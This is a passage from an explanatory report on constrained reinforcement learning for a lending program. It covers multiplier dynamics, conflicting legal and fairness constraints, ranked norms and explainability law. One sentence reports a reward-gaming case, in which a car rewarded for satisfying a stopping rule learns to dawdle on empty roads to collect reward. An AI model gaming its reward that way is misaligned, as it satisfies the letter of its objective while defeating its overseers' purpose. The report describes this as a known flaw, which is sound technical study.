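So far the lender has found the best rates for each λ immediately. A neural network changes gradually, which can cause swings even at a step size that would otherwise be harmless. With η = 1, the lender's multiplier would reach 0.1 in the second month and stay there. But suppose its program moves the rates only a fifth of the way towards their best values each month. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the gap is above the limit, and by the time the gap falls to the limit, the multiplier is about 0.24, more than twice the right value. The rates therefore keep moving in the same direction, and the gap falls to 0.05 before it rises again.

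Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on an analysis from 1988 that treats the policy and the multiplier as changing continuously. Together they obey

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0.$$

Here x stands for the policy's parameters, ẋ for their speed and ẍ for their acceleration, while g is the excess over the limit, ∇g is its gradient and α is the multiplier's learning rate. The equation is that of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A, which measures how sharply the objective curves, acts as the friction. For the lender, the equation reduces to g̈ + 2ġ + 2αg = 0, so if α is above 0.5, g oscillates around zero in swings that die out. If the profit curves were straight lines, there would be no friction and the swings would never stop.

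Control engineers call the ordinary multiplier update *integral* control, because the multiplier depends on the running total of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which gives the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the latest excess over the limit, I is the running total, which may not fall below zero, and ∂ is the latest rise in the cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term raises the multiplier sharply while the excess is large and vanishes when the excess does, so the multiplier doesn't stay too high afterward. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still necessary because with K_P = 2 and no other terms, the multiplier would shrink as the lender's gap approached the limit, and the gap would settle at 0.133.

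The table shows the slow lender with K_I = 1, first without a proportional term and then with K_P = 2.

| Month | Gap, K_P = 0 | Gap, K_P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.094 |
| 7 | 0.052 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.098 |
| 14 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The gap is above the limit in ten of the first 24 months without the proportional term, but noticeably above it in only three with the term. The same term would harm a lender that finds its best rates immediately. For that lender, a K_P of 0.5 would reduce the largest stable step size from 2 to 1, because the program would respond in full to a month-old measurement.

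Stooke and colleagues tested their rule on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary method caused swings or overshoot in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term damped most of the swings and kept returns high. Raising the integral rate also removed the swings, unlike in the lender example, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered returns. The two cases probably differ because a network learns slowly, so a fast multiplier can correct it before the cost has moved far.

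The units of profit also affect whether the multiplier settles. If the lender starts to record profit in units a tenth as large, every profit figure is ten times higher and the right multiplier becomes 1. With a step size of 2.5, the multiplier used to cycle forever, but now it settles smoothly, although the lending hasn't changed. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's effect on the policy to match the reward's. In their tests, the program then learned nearly the same way when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or by 10.

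### Several multipliers acting on one policy

Suppose a federal rule, a state rule and the lender's own code of conduct all limit the same gap to 0.1, and the program gives each rule a multiplier with a step size of 0.8. Any one multiplier would settle quickly on its own. Together they act like a single multiplier with a step size of 2.4, and the gap oscillates indefinitely. Constraints can also require opposite changes to the policy, so that their penalties cancel and the policy hardly changes while both constraints remain violated.

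Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested how well PID multipliers work under such coupling. A simulated ball had to circle a point within a boundary, below one speed and above another. They tried 30 combinations of the three PID settings, with five training runs each. Only a narrow range, with K_I around 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. With a single constraint, Stooke and colleagues had found good results for K_I from about 0.0001 to 0.1. Lim and Yoo's curves average over the other two settings, so a poor average may hide a good combination, and the test covers only one task. Still, the result suggests that settings that work for each of a lender's duties alone may fail when the lender combines them.

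The paper's own method, LOCU, recalculates the weights at each update instead of letting them accumulate. It finds the policy change that would improve the reward fastest and the one that would affect each constraint fastest. These directions often overlap, so LOCU converts them into perpendicular ones with a technique from quantum chemistry that treats them equally, regardless of order. It ignores constraints that one small step cannot break and groups nearly identical directions. Then it finds the step that improves the reward most while respecting every remaining limit. If the policy already breaks some limits, LOCU looks for a step that reduces those violations without worsening the constraints the policy satisfies.

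In the ball task, Lim and Yoo narrowed the permitted region or added near-copies of the constraints. In both cases, LOCU stayed within every limit and its return fell by about 21%. The other methods often broke limits, and their returns fell by 26–49% in one case and 13–32% in the other. On a two-legged robot with six constraints, a competing method put large weights on constraints where they did little good, although tilt and height were about 30 times over their limits. LOCU avoided this, and it still stayed within every limit when Lim and Yoo added looser copies of the constraints, for a total of 18. LOCU is not guaranteed to find the best policy overall. Like most such methods, it also assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

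### Three rules that cannot hold together

That assumption can fail even when every rule is reasonable by itself. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces infeasibility to either an imperfectly trained policy or badly designed constraints. In its braking example, a car is still clear of the obstacle but moving too fast to stop, so a violation is already certain. Likewise, a lender with a yearly limit of 0.1 and a gap of 0.21 in each of the first eleven months cannot comply whatever it does in December.

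Rules can also conflict from the start. Suppose that a banking supervisor worried about defaults caps approvals in B at 40%, and that a merger agreement obliges the lender to approve at least 60% in A. With the limit on the gap, the lender has three rules:

$$a - b \le 0.1, \qquad b \le 0.4, \qquad a \ge 0.6.$$

The violations, counted as negative when there is slack, always have the same sum:

$$(a - b - 0.1) + (b - 0.4) + (0.6 - a) = 0.1.$$

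No choice of rates can make all three terms zero or less. If each rule has a multiplier with the same step size η, the sum of the multipliers rises by at least 0.1η every month, without end.

The rates themselves do settle, at the point where all three multipliers grow equally fast. There, each rule's share of the violation is inversely proportional to its step size:

$$v_i = 0.1 \times \frac{1/\eta_i}{1/\eta_1 + 1/\eta_2 + 1/\eta_3}$$

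| Step size for the gap, the cap in B and the floor in A | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.105 |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.552 | 0.405 | 0.148 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.148 |

An engineer who raises one step size to speed up learning therefore also decides which rule the lender comes closest to obeying. No manager or lawyer has approved that decision, and no one can detect it from a log that records only rates and profits.

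The growing multipliers cause further trouble when the law changes. With step sizes of 0.5, the multiplier on the gap is about 2 after 120 updates, which is ten years of monthly updates or four months of daily ones. If the other two rules are then removed, no other multiplier offsets it, and at its next step the program approves everyone in B and refuses everyone in A.

A cap (section 4) stops the multipliers from growing, but *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that it amounts to relaxing some of the constraints, usually only a few. In the lender's case, once all three multipliers reach the same cap, their effects on each rate cancel. The lender returns to its most profitable rates, 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap of 0.2 accounts for the entire violation. If LOCU started from these rates, it would leave them unchanged, because it cannot narrow the gap without breaking another rule.

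A lender can tell the two failures apart by plotting the multipliers. Oscillating multipliers rise and fall, while contradictory rules make them climb together as the violations stay constant. When the rules are this simple, a lawyer can find the contradiction by hand before release by adding up the three inequalities.

### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

Some fairness criteria conflict mathematically, so designers can know in advance not to impose all of them. In the example from section 2, each branch has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in A and 50 in B, and the lender approves 70% of the good borrowers in each. Suppose the lender also wants approved applicants to repay at the same rate in both branches. In B, 35 of the 40 approved applicants repay, or 87.5%. To match this rate in A, where it approves 56 good borrowers, the lender must approve 64 people in total, of whom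 8 will default. It then lends to 40% of the people in A who would default, but to only 10% of those in B.

This follows from counting. If p is the share of a group who would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, and t the share of good borrowers approved, then the share of future defaulters approved is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t.$$

When v and t are the same in both groups, this share can differ only because of p, the *base rate*. Since p/(1 − p) is 4 in A and 1 in B, the share is four times as high in A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed the same kind of conflict in tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, where several of the proposed criteria cannot all hold if reoffending rates differ between groups.

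Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, say, 70% repay.
- Balance for good borrowers: their average score, x, is the same in both groups.
- Balance for future defaulters: their average score, y, is the same in both groups.

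With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This gives y = 4(1 − x) for A and y = 1 − x for B. Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the lender knows exactly who will repay. If x is 0.9, future defaulters must average 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B.

The theorem explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica objected that the tool's errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, while its defenders replied that it was calibrated for both. Both claims can be true, and no adjustment of the scores would have satisfied both sides.

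The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that satisfying the conditions approximately requires coming close to one of these cases. In practice, a small tolerance can be enough when base rates are close. With base rates of 0.52 and 0.50 and x = 0.9, future defaulters have average scores of 0.108 in one group and 0.100 in the other, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The theorem also does not rule out the lender's limit on approval rates, which is not one of the three conditions. A lender can keep calibrated scores for setting its reserves and use a different criterion for approvals, but it then has to say which criterion it has given up.

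### Relaxing limits at a stated cost

When the rules conflict, something has to give, and the lender can at least put a price on each violation openly. *Resilient constrained learning*, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the program loosen each limit by an amount u and charges it for doing so. With the formula from *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), turned round to maximise a reward, the problem becomes

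$$\max_{\pi,\,u \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i + u_i.$$

The solution loosens each limit by its multiplier divided by β, so it loosens a limit more when meeting it would lower the objective more. With β = 10, the lender's multipliers stop growing at 0.375 for the gap and 0.3125 for each of the others, and the lender sets rates of 0.569 and 0.431. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) points out that designers can rarely tell in advance what loosening a particular constraint will do. This is a reason to let the program choose the policy and the relaxation together.

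The lender can also penalize some violations more heavily than others. If the penalty for breaking the floor in A is ten times each of the other two, and all the penalties are high, the rates are about 0.595 and 0.448, the same as in the last row of the step-size table. The step sizes were acting as implicit penalty weights. Writing the weights into the objective lets a lawyer read and dispute them.

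Squared penalties spread the violation, so the lender breaks three rules slightly instead of one badly. That seems sensible if the harm grows with the size of the breach, but it is a poor choice if each breach carries a fixed fine regardless of size. The method also relaxes limits that the lender could meet. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) notes that a smaller β allows larger relaxations and that the strict limits return only as β grows without bound. With β = 10 and the gap limit as its only rule, the lender would choose a gap of 0.109 even though it could comply. A lender should therefore use relaxation only after establishing that its rules conflict.

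### Ranking the rules

Under strict priority, the program satisfies the most important rule first, then comes as close as it can to satisfying the next, and considers profit last. Only the lender's lowest-ranked rule is violated. If that rule is the floor in A, the rates are 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. If it is the cap in B, they are 0.6 and 0.5, and if it is the limit on the gap, they are 0.6 and 0.4.

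Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, show how to turn such a ranking into weights. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) The original restraining bolt technique, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, gave a program extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfied a logical formula. As the researchers explain in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a car rewarded for satisfying the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" also satisfies it when there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to dawdle on empty roads to collect rewards. The newer version punishes violations instead.

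Their Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts work as follows:

1. The designers write each norm as a formula in temporal logic that describes its violation, and rank the norms.
2. A small tracker for each norm joins the state, so that the program can tell when a sequence of actions has broken the norm.
3. An algorithm finds the policies that are best for at least one set of weights. Among these, it picks the one that breaks the top norm least, then the second norm, and so on.
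4. A linear program finds the smallest weights that make this policy beat all the others:

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_N > 0}\; r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot V^{\pi^*}(s) \ge w \cdot V^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon$$

The vector V^π(s) contains the negative of the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, and the expected ordinary reward, when policy π is followed from state s. The vector w contains the norm weights r₁ to r_N and a 1 for the reward. The inequality must hold for every competing policy π and every state s.

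Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal under these weights respects it. If the norms never conflict, there is also a policy that minimises violations of all of them at once. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't apply to a program that is still learning.

In the case studies, a merchant crosses a grid, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. One norm requires it to reach the market before sunset, and a lower-ranked norm forbids it to enter areas with bandits. Every route to the market passes through one such area. With only the lower norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the unavoidable area and avoided a second one, although the route through the second offered more goods. In another test, a merchant attacked by bandits had to hand over its goods,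 a duty that arises only after it has broken another norm. In the last test, a norm forbade the merchant to cut wood, except after 15 steps and only while it carried none. It left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second once the exception applied, and obeyed the ban after that. Since each norm has its own value estimates, designers can suspend one without restarting training, which would help a lender when a rule lapses.

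The ranking can't be inferred from the weights. In the bandit test, the higher-ranked norm had a weight of 15.5 and the lower-ranked one 57.5, probably because the merchant also earns rewards at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. If the lender ranks the gap first, the cap in B second and the floor in A last, weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05 are enough, even though the first two requirements differ in rank.

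Computing the weights for two norms on that small map took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Loosening the ranking

Strict priority has a more basic weakness when outcomes are uncertain. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk, so the car never leaves the garage. Similarly, a lender whose top norm was to avoid defaults would never lend, because any loan might default.

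They propose to search for the weights by trial. The program trains with one set of weights, and the designers score the resulting policy by

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} \times \text{compliance}_i .$$

Compliance is 1 if the policy never breaks norm i and lower otherwise, and w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. A very large b restores the strict ranking. With a moderate b, a big improvement in compliance with a minor norm can outweigh a slight drop in compliance with a major one. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next weights to try.

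They tested this on the game Pac-Man with b = 10 and 100 sets of weights for each group of norms. In one test, the program had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, while a lower-ranked norm forbade eating ghosts at all. PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly, missed the deadline in under 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the minimum needed to meet it. DQN, which estimates the value of each action, missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When the program had to learn from images of the game, training failed for all the conflicting norms. In a related test, raising b mostly improved compliance with the major norm slightly and made compliance with the minor one much worse.

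This version scales to larger problems but loses the proof that the weights enforce the ranking. Both versions need someone to supply the ranking. A lender facing a conflict between a supervisor's cap and a fairness rule may find that no statute specifies which takes priority.

### Voting and referral

If nobody can rank the rules, officials could vote on the options instead. Suppose each rule has an official who gives the lowest rank to the option that breaks it.

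| Official responsible for | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| The cap in B | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| The floor in A | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 |

Two of the three officials prefer (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.4), two prefer (0.5, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4), and two prefer (0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.5). The majority's preferences are therefore circular, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the officials vote on two options first and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the order of voting decides the outcome, much as the step sizes did. Tie rules have a similar effect, as in Meta's controllers, where a tie leaves the bid unchanged (section 7). A vote also doesn't measure how badly an option breaks a rule, and it can't release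 a lender from a legal duty.

Where the rules are laws, the best answer is for the program to refer the conflict between them, rather than individual applications, to a person. No single loan creates the contradiction, so a loan officer who reviews applications one by one cannot resolve it. The program can report that the rules are 0.1 apart, and that the lender earns 0.52 if it breaks the limit on the gap and 0.51 if it breaks either of the other rules. Someone with authority over the rules, such as the supervisor or a court, can then change one of them.

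The approach is weakest while the lender waits for the conflict to be resolved. If it stopped operating, as many safety systems do when they meet a problem they cannot solve, its approval rate in A would be zero, which is 0.6 below the floor. Its managers should therefore choose and record an interim policy before the conflict arises.

### Overseers who contradict each other

A program that learns its limits from people can fail to detect that their requirements contradict each other. Suppose it estimates the largest acceptable gap from their answers, and its model treats each answer as the true limit plus a random error of typically 0.1. The compliance officer always answers 0 and the sales manager always answers 0.2. After 50 answers from each, and with no strong prior, Bayes' rule gives a limit of 0.10 with a 95% range of about 0.08 to 0.12. The range is narrow even though neither person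 would accept the estimate. If the manager answers twice as often as the officer, the estimate moves to 0.133, because the person who answers more often has more influence on it.

The fault lies in the model's assumption that both people describe the same limit with equal accuracy. A better model also estimates each overseer's reliability. This requires questions with known answers, because a disagreement looks the same whichever person is wrong. Suppose that courts have ruled on 20 practices, and that the officer judged 18 of them correctly and the manager 12. Starting from a uniform prior, the program estimates their reliability at 86% and 59%. If the officer then calls a new practice unlawful and the manager calls it lawful, and both views were equally likely to be right beforehand, the probability that it is unlawful is 81%, assuming that they make mistakes independently. The program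 must also count an opinion only once, however often the same person repeats it.

Sometimes the overseers agree on every fact but want different things. The manager may know the law and care more about growth. How often each overseer has been correct then doesn't determine whose preference should count, and a model that treats their disagreement as error will be wrong. The lender has to state who decides what, for instance that the officer's answers settle legal limits and the manager's settle loan terms. The program can then exclude the manager's 50 answers about the gap from its estimate.

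## Whether the adjusted system can still be explained

The remaining problem from section 1 is loss of interpretability, which affects whether anyone can explain why an adjusting system acts as it does. How serious this is depends on who wants the explanation. A refused applicant wants to know the reason for that one decision. A manager or a judge may want to know why the policy is the way it is, such as why the cut-off in branch A is 640 rather than 620. An auditor may only need to know whether the lender stays within its limit.

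Auditors lose less than applicants and managers when a system keeps adjusting, because auditors can often do their job without the other two explanations. Imana and colleagues measured the effect of Meta's system from outside, although Meta doesn't even tell its advertisers when it has changed a bid. An auditor has to measure the gap every month instead of once if the system keeps adjusting, but each measurement is no harder than before.

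### What a limit and a multiplier make clear

Constraints can make a system easier to explain. The lender can publish its limit of 0.1, whereas a network trained on profit alone has no stated limit to publish. The multiplier λ, read as a price, also gives a short and exact reason for each decision. At an approval rate *a*, the last loan in A earns 1.2 − 2*a*, and the lender grants it if that is more than λ. At a rate *b*, the last loan in B earns 0.8 − 2*b*, and the lender grants it even at a loss, as long as the loss is less than λ.

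Lending to an applicant in A who ranks 58% of the way down a list ordered from safest to riskiest would earn 0.04. If λ is 0.05, the lender refuses her because the penalty for widening the gap is greater than the profit.

This explanation is clear but legally awkward. The lender would have granted a loan that earned 0.04 to someone in group B, because the charge becomes a subsidy for that group. An honest answer to the rejected applicant is therefore also evidence of disparate treatment (section 3), which gives the lender a reason to be vague. If the lender used group data only to choose a scoring formula (section 3), λ would not enter into individual decisions, but the lender would have to explain its choice of formula.

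### The same file in consecutive months

In section 4, λ rose from 0 in the first month to 0.05 in the second, and the approval rate in A fell from 60% to 57.5%. An applicant in A who ranks 58% of the way down gets a loan in the first month, but the lender refuses another with an identical file in the second. The lender raised λ because it had approved too many people in A compared with B, so the second applicant's refusal depends on decisions about other people, including the approval of the first.

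The value of λ depends on more earlier decisions every month. With 100 applicants per branch each month, its value in the fourth month depends on 600 earlier decisions.

When a bank's own borrowing costs rise, it raises its cut-off and lends less, so someone it refuses in March might have got a loan in February. Few people would call that refusal unexplained. But higher borrowing costs make loans harder to get in both branches, while a rise in λ makes them harder to get in A and easier in B. An applicant in A may accept that credit has tightened and still ask why it tightened only for her group.

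The problem affects few people if the multiplier settles. As the approval rate in A falls from 60% to 55%, whether an applicant is approved depends on the month for only 5% of A's applicants. With the step size of 2.5 from section 9, the rate alternates between 60% and 47.5% for as long as the program runs, and approval depends on the month for 12.5% of them.

The policy that refused someone may also have been replaced by the time he asks why. An applicant who ranks 43% of the way down in B is refused in the second month, when the approval rate there is 42.5%. If he complains a month later, when the rate is 43.8%, staff who run his file through the current program will see it approve him.

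### Decisions that depend on chance

The best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Suppose a lender can either approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B or approve 50% of each, and it picks between these two settings at random with equal probability (section 4). An applicant who ranks 55% of the way down group A gets a loan under the first setting but not the second. The lender can explain why she had a one-half chance of a loan, but it can't explain the outcome by anything about her, because the random choice of setting decided it.

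People accept some lotteries when they can check that the draw was honest. The lender could deposit a sealed list of random numbers with an auditor before any applications arrive. Without such a record, it could blame bad luck whenever it refuses an applicant who ranks between 50% and 60%. If it draws separately for each of these applicants, an auditor relying on statistics needs about 200 of them to tell a true chance of 50% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence. With 50 applicants a month in A, about five fall in that range, so the check takes more than three years.

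The lender could replace the coin with Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' running multiplier (section 4). Staff could then trace every refusal to a cause, but the cause would be what happened to other people last month.

### What lenders have to explain by law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The April 2026 changes described in section 3 concern other parts of the regulation.

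In the second month, the lender could truthfully list a short credit history and high debts as its reasons. That list would help the applicant improve her file, but it would be equally true of the identical applicant who got a loan a month earlier, and it leaves out the change in the cut-off. The duty to give reasons seems to cover the factors that counted against her but not why the cut-off was set at that level.

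In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't refuse to explain a system because the system is complex. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information that Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

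The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation suits a fixed policy better than one that adjusts. In the second month, the lender could tell the refused applicant in A that she would have got the loan if she had ranked 57% of the way down instead of 58%. If she improves her file by that much and applies again a month later, the rate has fallen to 56.3%, so the lender refuses her again even though its explanation of the first refusal was correct.

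An expert in the Austrian case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after the customer's own, so that the customer could check what the company had told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not make this a general requirement. A lender that changes λ every month could not produce such a list, because each rule lasts only a month. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A lender might have to do this to justify λ, since its value depends on hundreds of other applicants.

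*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions that have significant adverse effects and rely on certain high-risk systems. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing association Leaseurope, points out that systems that evaluate creditworthiness are high-risk.

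It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use this right yet. The Act began to apply generally in August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and Article 86 took effect at the same time. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk classification of credit systems until December 2, 2027. It left Article 86 unchanged, so the right is in force but depends on a classification that does not apply yet.

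The amended Act also exempts most systems that are already in service on that date, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving a multiplier as the designers planned probably doesn't change the design. A private lender that starts using an adjusting system before December 2027 might therefore avoid Article 86 for years, and its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Rules that became their own evidence

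A lender with a complex model might try to explain it by extracting simple rules from its decisions. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026; a different Liu from those in sections 6 and 8) tested how far such rules can be trusted. Liu trained eight neural networks, each from a different random starting point, on each of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-jointed arm. Liu divided each measurement, such as the pole's angle, into four ranges, and every combination of ranges formed a cell. An action became the rule for a cell if the network had taken it there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits.

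Liu then tested six properties that people tend to lump together as "auditability".

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the record | Replay each recorded step and check for later edits | Passed in both tasks |
| Exact coding | Rebuild the record from a compressed version | Passed in both tasks |
| Rule coverage | Share of a combined policy's steps to which some rule applied | 98.3% (pole), 95.7% (arm) |
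| Agreement in behaviour | Share of new states in which two networks chose the same action | 51.4% (pole only) |
| Quality of the combination | Score of a policy built from all eight sets of rules | Below the average network (pole), above it (arm) |
| Reliability of value estimates | Whether estimates of future reward could guide a combined policy | Failed in both tasks |

In a further experiment on both tasks, Liu imposed the rules on the networks during training. Whenever a rule applied, the program blocked every other action, and every 50 episodes it re-extracted the rules from the accumulated record. In the pole task, 68% of the observations used to extract the final rules came from steps on which a rule had determined the action. In all eight runs, the program never withdrew a rule or changed a rule's prescribed action, because it never collected the data that could have contradicted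 one.

The rules covered 76% of these networks' test steps, compared with 48% after ordinary training. But where a rule applied, the network itself would have chosen the same action only 68% of the time, down from 89%. An auditor who looked only at coverage would have wrongly concluded that the rules described these networks better. The average score also fell from 327 to 272 out of 500, with large differences between runs. All four networks that had reached 500 without the rules did worse with them, and three of the other four improved.

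A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff notice that the model usually refuses people with less than two years of credit history, and they make this a fixed rule for consistency. The lender then refuses all such applicants, so none of them gets the chance to repay a loan. A year later, far more decisions fit the rule, but the lender has learned nothing new about whether such applicants would repay.

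### Similar rules, different behaviour

Two of the pole networks had 58% of their combined rules in common, and their rules prescribed the same action in all 77 cells that they shared. But the networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of 10,000 new states, about as often as expected by chance.

Liu suggests that the cells were too coarse, so networks could share a rule for a cell and still differ in most states inside it. The networks also spent their time in different situations. In the states that one network visited, that network split its choices almost evenly between the two actions, while the other chose the same action 4,994 times out of 5,000. Liu also collected rules from the whole of training, which probably contributed because the rules partly describe earlier versions of each network. Rules extracted from a year of the lender's decisions would similarly mix decisions made under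 twelve different values of λ.

Combining the rules gave mixed results. Liu's combined policy followed whichever matching rule had been most consistent in the record. It scored 206 on the pole task, where the eight networks averaged 331 and four of them scored 500. On the arm task, where every network got the lowest possible score of −500, it scored −443. Picking a matching rule at random did much better, at −187.

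This happened because the record came from training, when the networks chose their actions partly at random, whereas in the test they always took the action they rated highest. When Liu extracted the rules from those top-rated actions instead, the combined policy's score rose to −142, and the random pick's fell to −234. A description of a network that acts partly at random can therefore be misleading once the network stops doing so.

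The study used two simple tasks and measured agreement for one pair of networks, so it can't show how often credit models have one of these properties without another. It does show that a lender should not offer evidence of one property as evidence of another, such as a perfect log as evidence that extracted rules describe the model.

### Showing the alternatives first

People can also explain a policy by comparing it with the alternatives they rejected. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, which lets people pick from a range of trade-offs (section 2), trains a single network to carry out all of them. The lender's managers would choose from a short list: a gap of 0.2 with a profit of 0.52, a gap of 0.1 with 0.515, or no gap with 0.50. If they chose the middle option, they could later justify it by showing that it halved the gap and reduced profit by about 1%.

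The framework was tested in two simulations based on real data. In the first, a program built a team of 100 employees from applicants who resembled the Belgian population, and had to treat men and women equally. In the second, it decided which credit card transactions to check for fraud, and had to treat customers from two continents equally. The hiring program achieved high fairness between the sexes with a minor loss of performance, and policies trained for one measure of group fairness usually did well on the others. In fraud detection, policies with similar performance differed widely on some fairness measures. A menu of policies is most useful in a case like this, because managers who looked only at performance would miss these differences in fairness.

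The menu explains why the policy took the form it did on the day the managers made their choice. In section 8, when business in B worsened, the cost of the same limit rose from 1% of profit to about 11%. The managers never chose to accept that higher cost, so the lender would have to recompute the menu and ask them to choose again.

The framework does less for individual applicants. At each step, the network receives how much of the chosen target remains and how many steps are left, so two identical job applicants may get different decisions if one is considered early in the process and the other late. The program also measures fairness over a window of recent decisions, which allows periods of unfair decisions within the window, as any limit on an average does (section 2).

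### Logs, replay, simpler policies and slower updates

The most useful remedy is to log, for every decision, the applicant's file, the program version, λ, the cut-offs, the prior and any random draw. Staff can then replay the decision exactly. For the applicant refused in the second month, they can show that the change in λ led to the refusal, because the program refuses her file with λ at 0.05 and approves it with λ at 0.

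Liu protected the study's logs by giving each entry a digital fingerprint that depended on all the entries before it. When Liu altered one reward in a copy, the copy failed verification at that entry. This method can reveal later edits, but it can't show that the lender's original entries were true.

Replay also does not explain where the inputs came from. The log would contain the Beta(5, 5) prior for B, for example, but the lender would have to document the source of that prior separately (section 6). And if a neural network produced the applicant's score, replay reproduces the score without explaining it.

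A simpler policy makes the score easier to explain. A lender that adds up points for income, debts and credit history can tell an applicant exactly where she lost points. But simplicity doesn't make the adjustment much easier to explain. The example lender has only two approval rates and one multiplier, and it still gives identical applicants different answers in consecutive months. Replacing a complex model with rules extracted from it may also reduce performance, as it did in Liu's pole task.

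If the lender revises λ only once a quarter, identical applicants get the same answer for three months at a time, and staff have only four versions a year to explain. But the lender also responds more slowly to drift. After the decline in B in section 8, the monthly excesses over the limit added up to 0.4. With quarterly updates of the same size, each excess lasts three times as long, so the total is 1.2. With a yearly review, the gap could stay at 0.3 for twelve months, for a total excess of 2.4.

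A reasonable compromise is to revise λ on fixed dates, with an early revision if the gap passes a second threshold, such as 0.15. Each time, the lender would record the old and new values, the measurements behind the change and who approved it. An applicant could still be refused the day after a revision when she would have got a loan the day before, but the lender could give her a dated reason for the difference.
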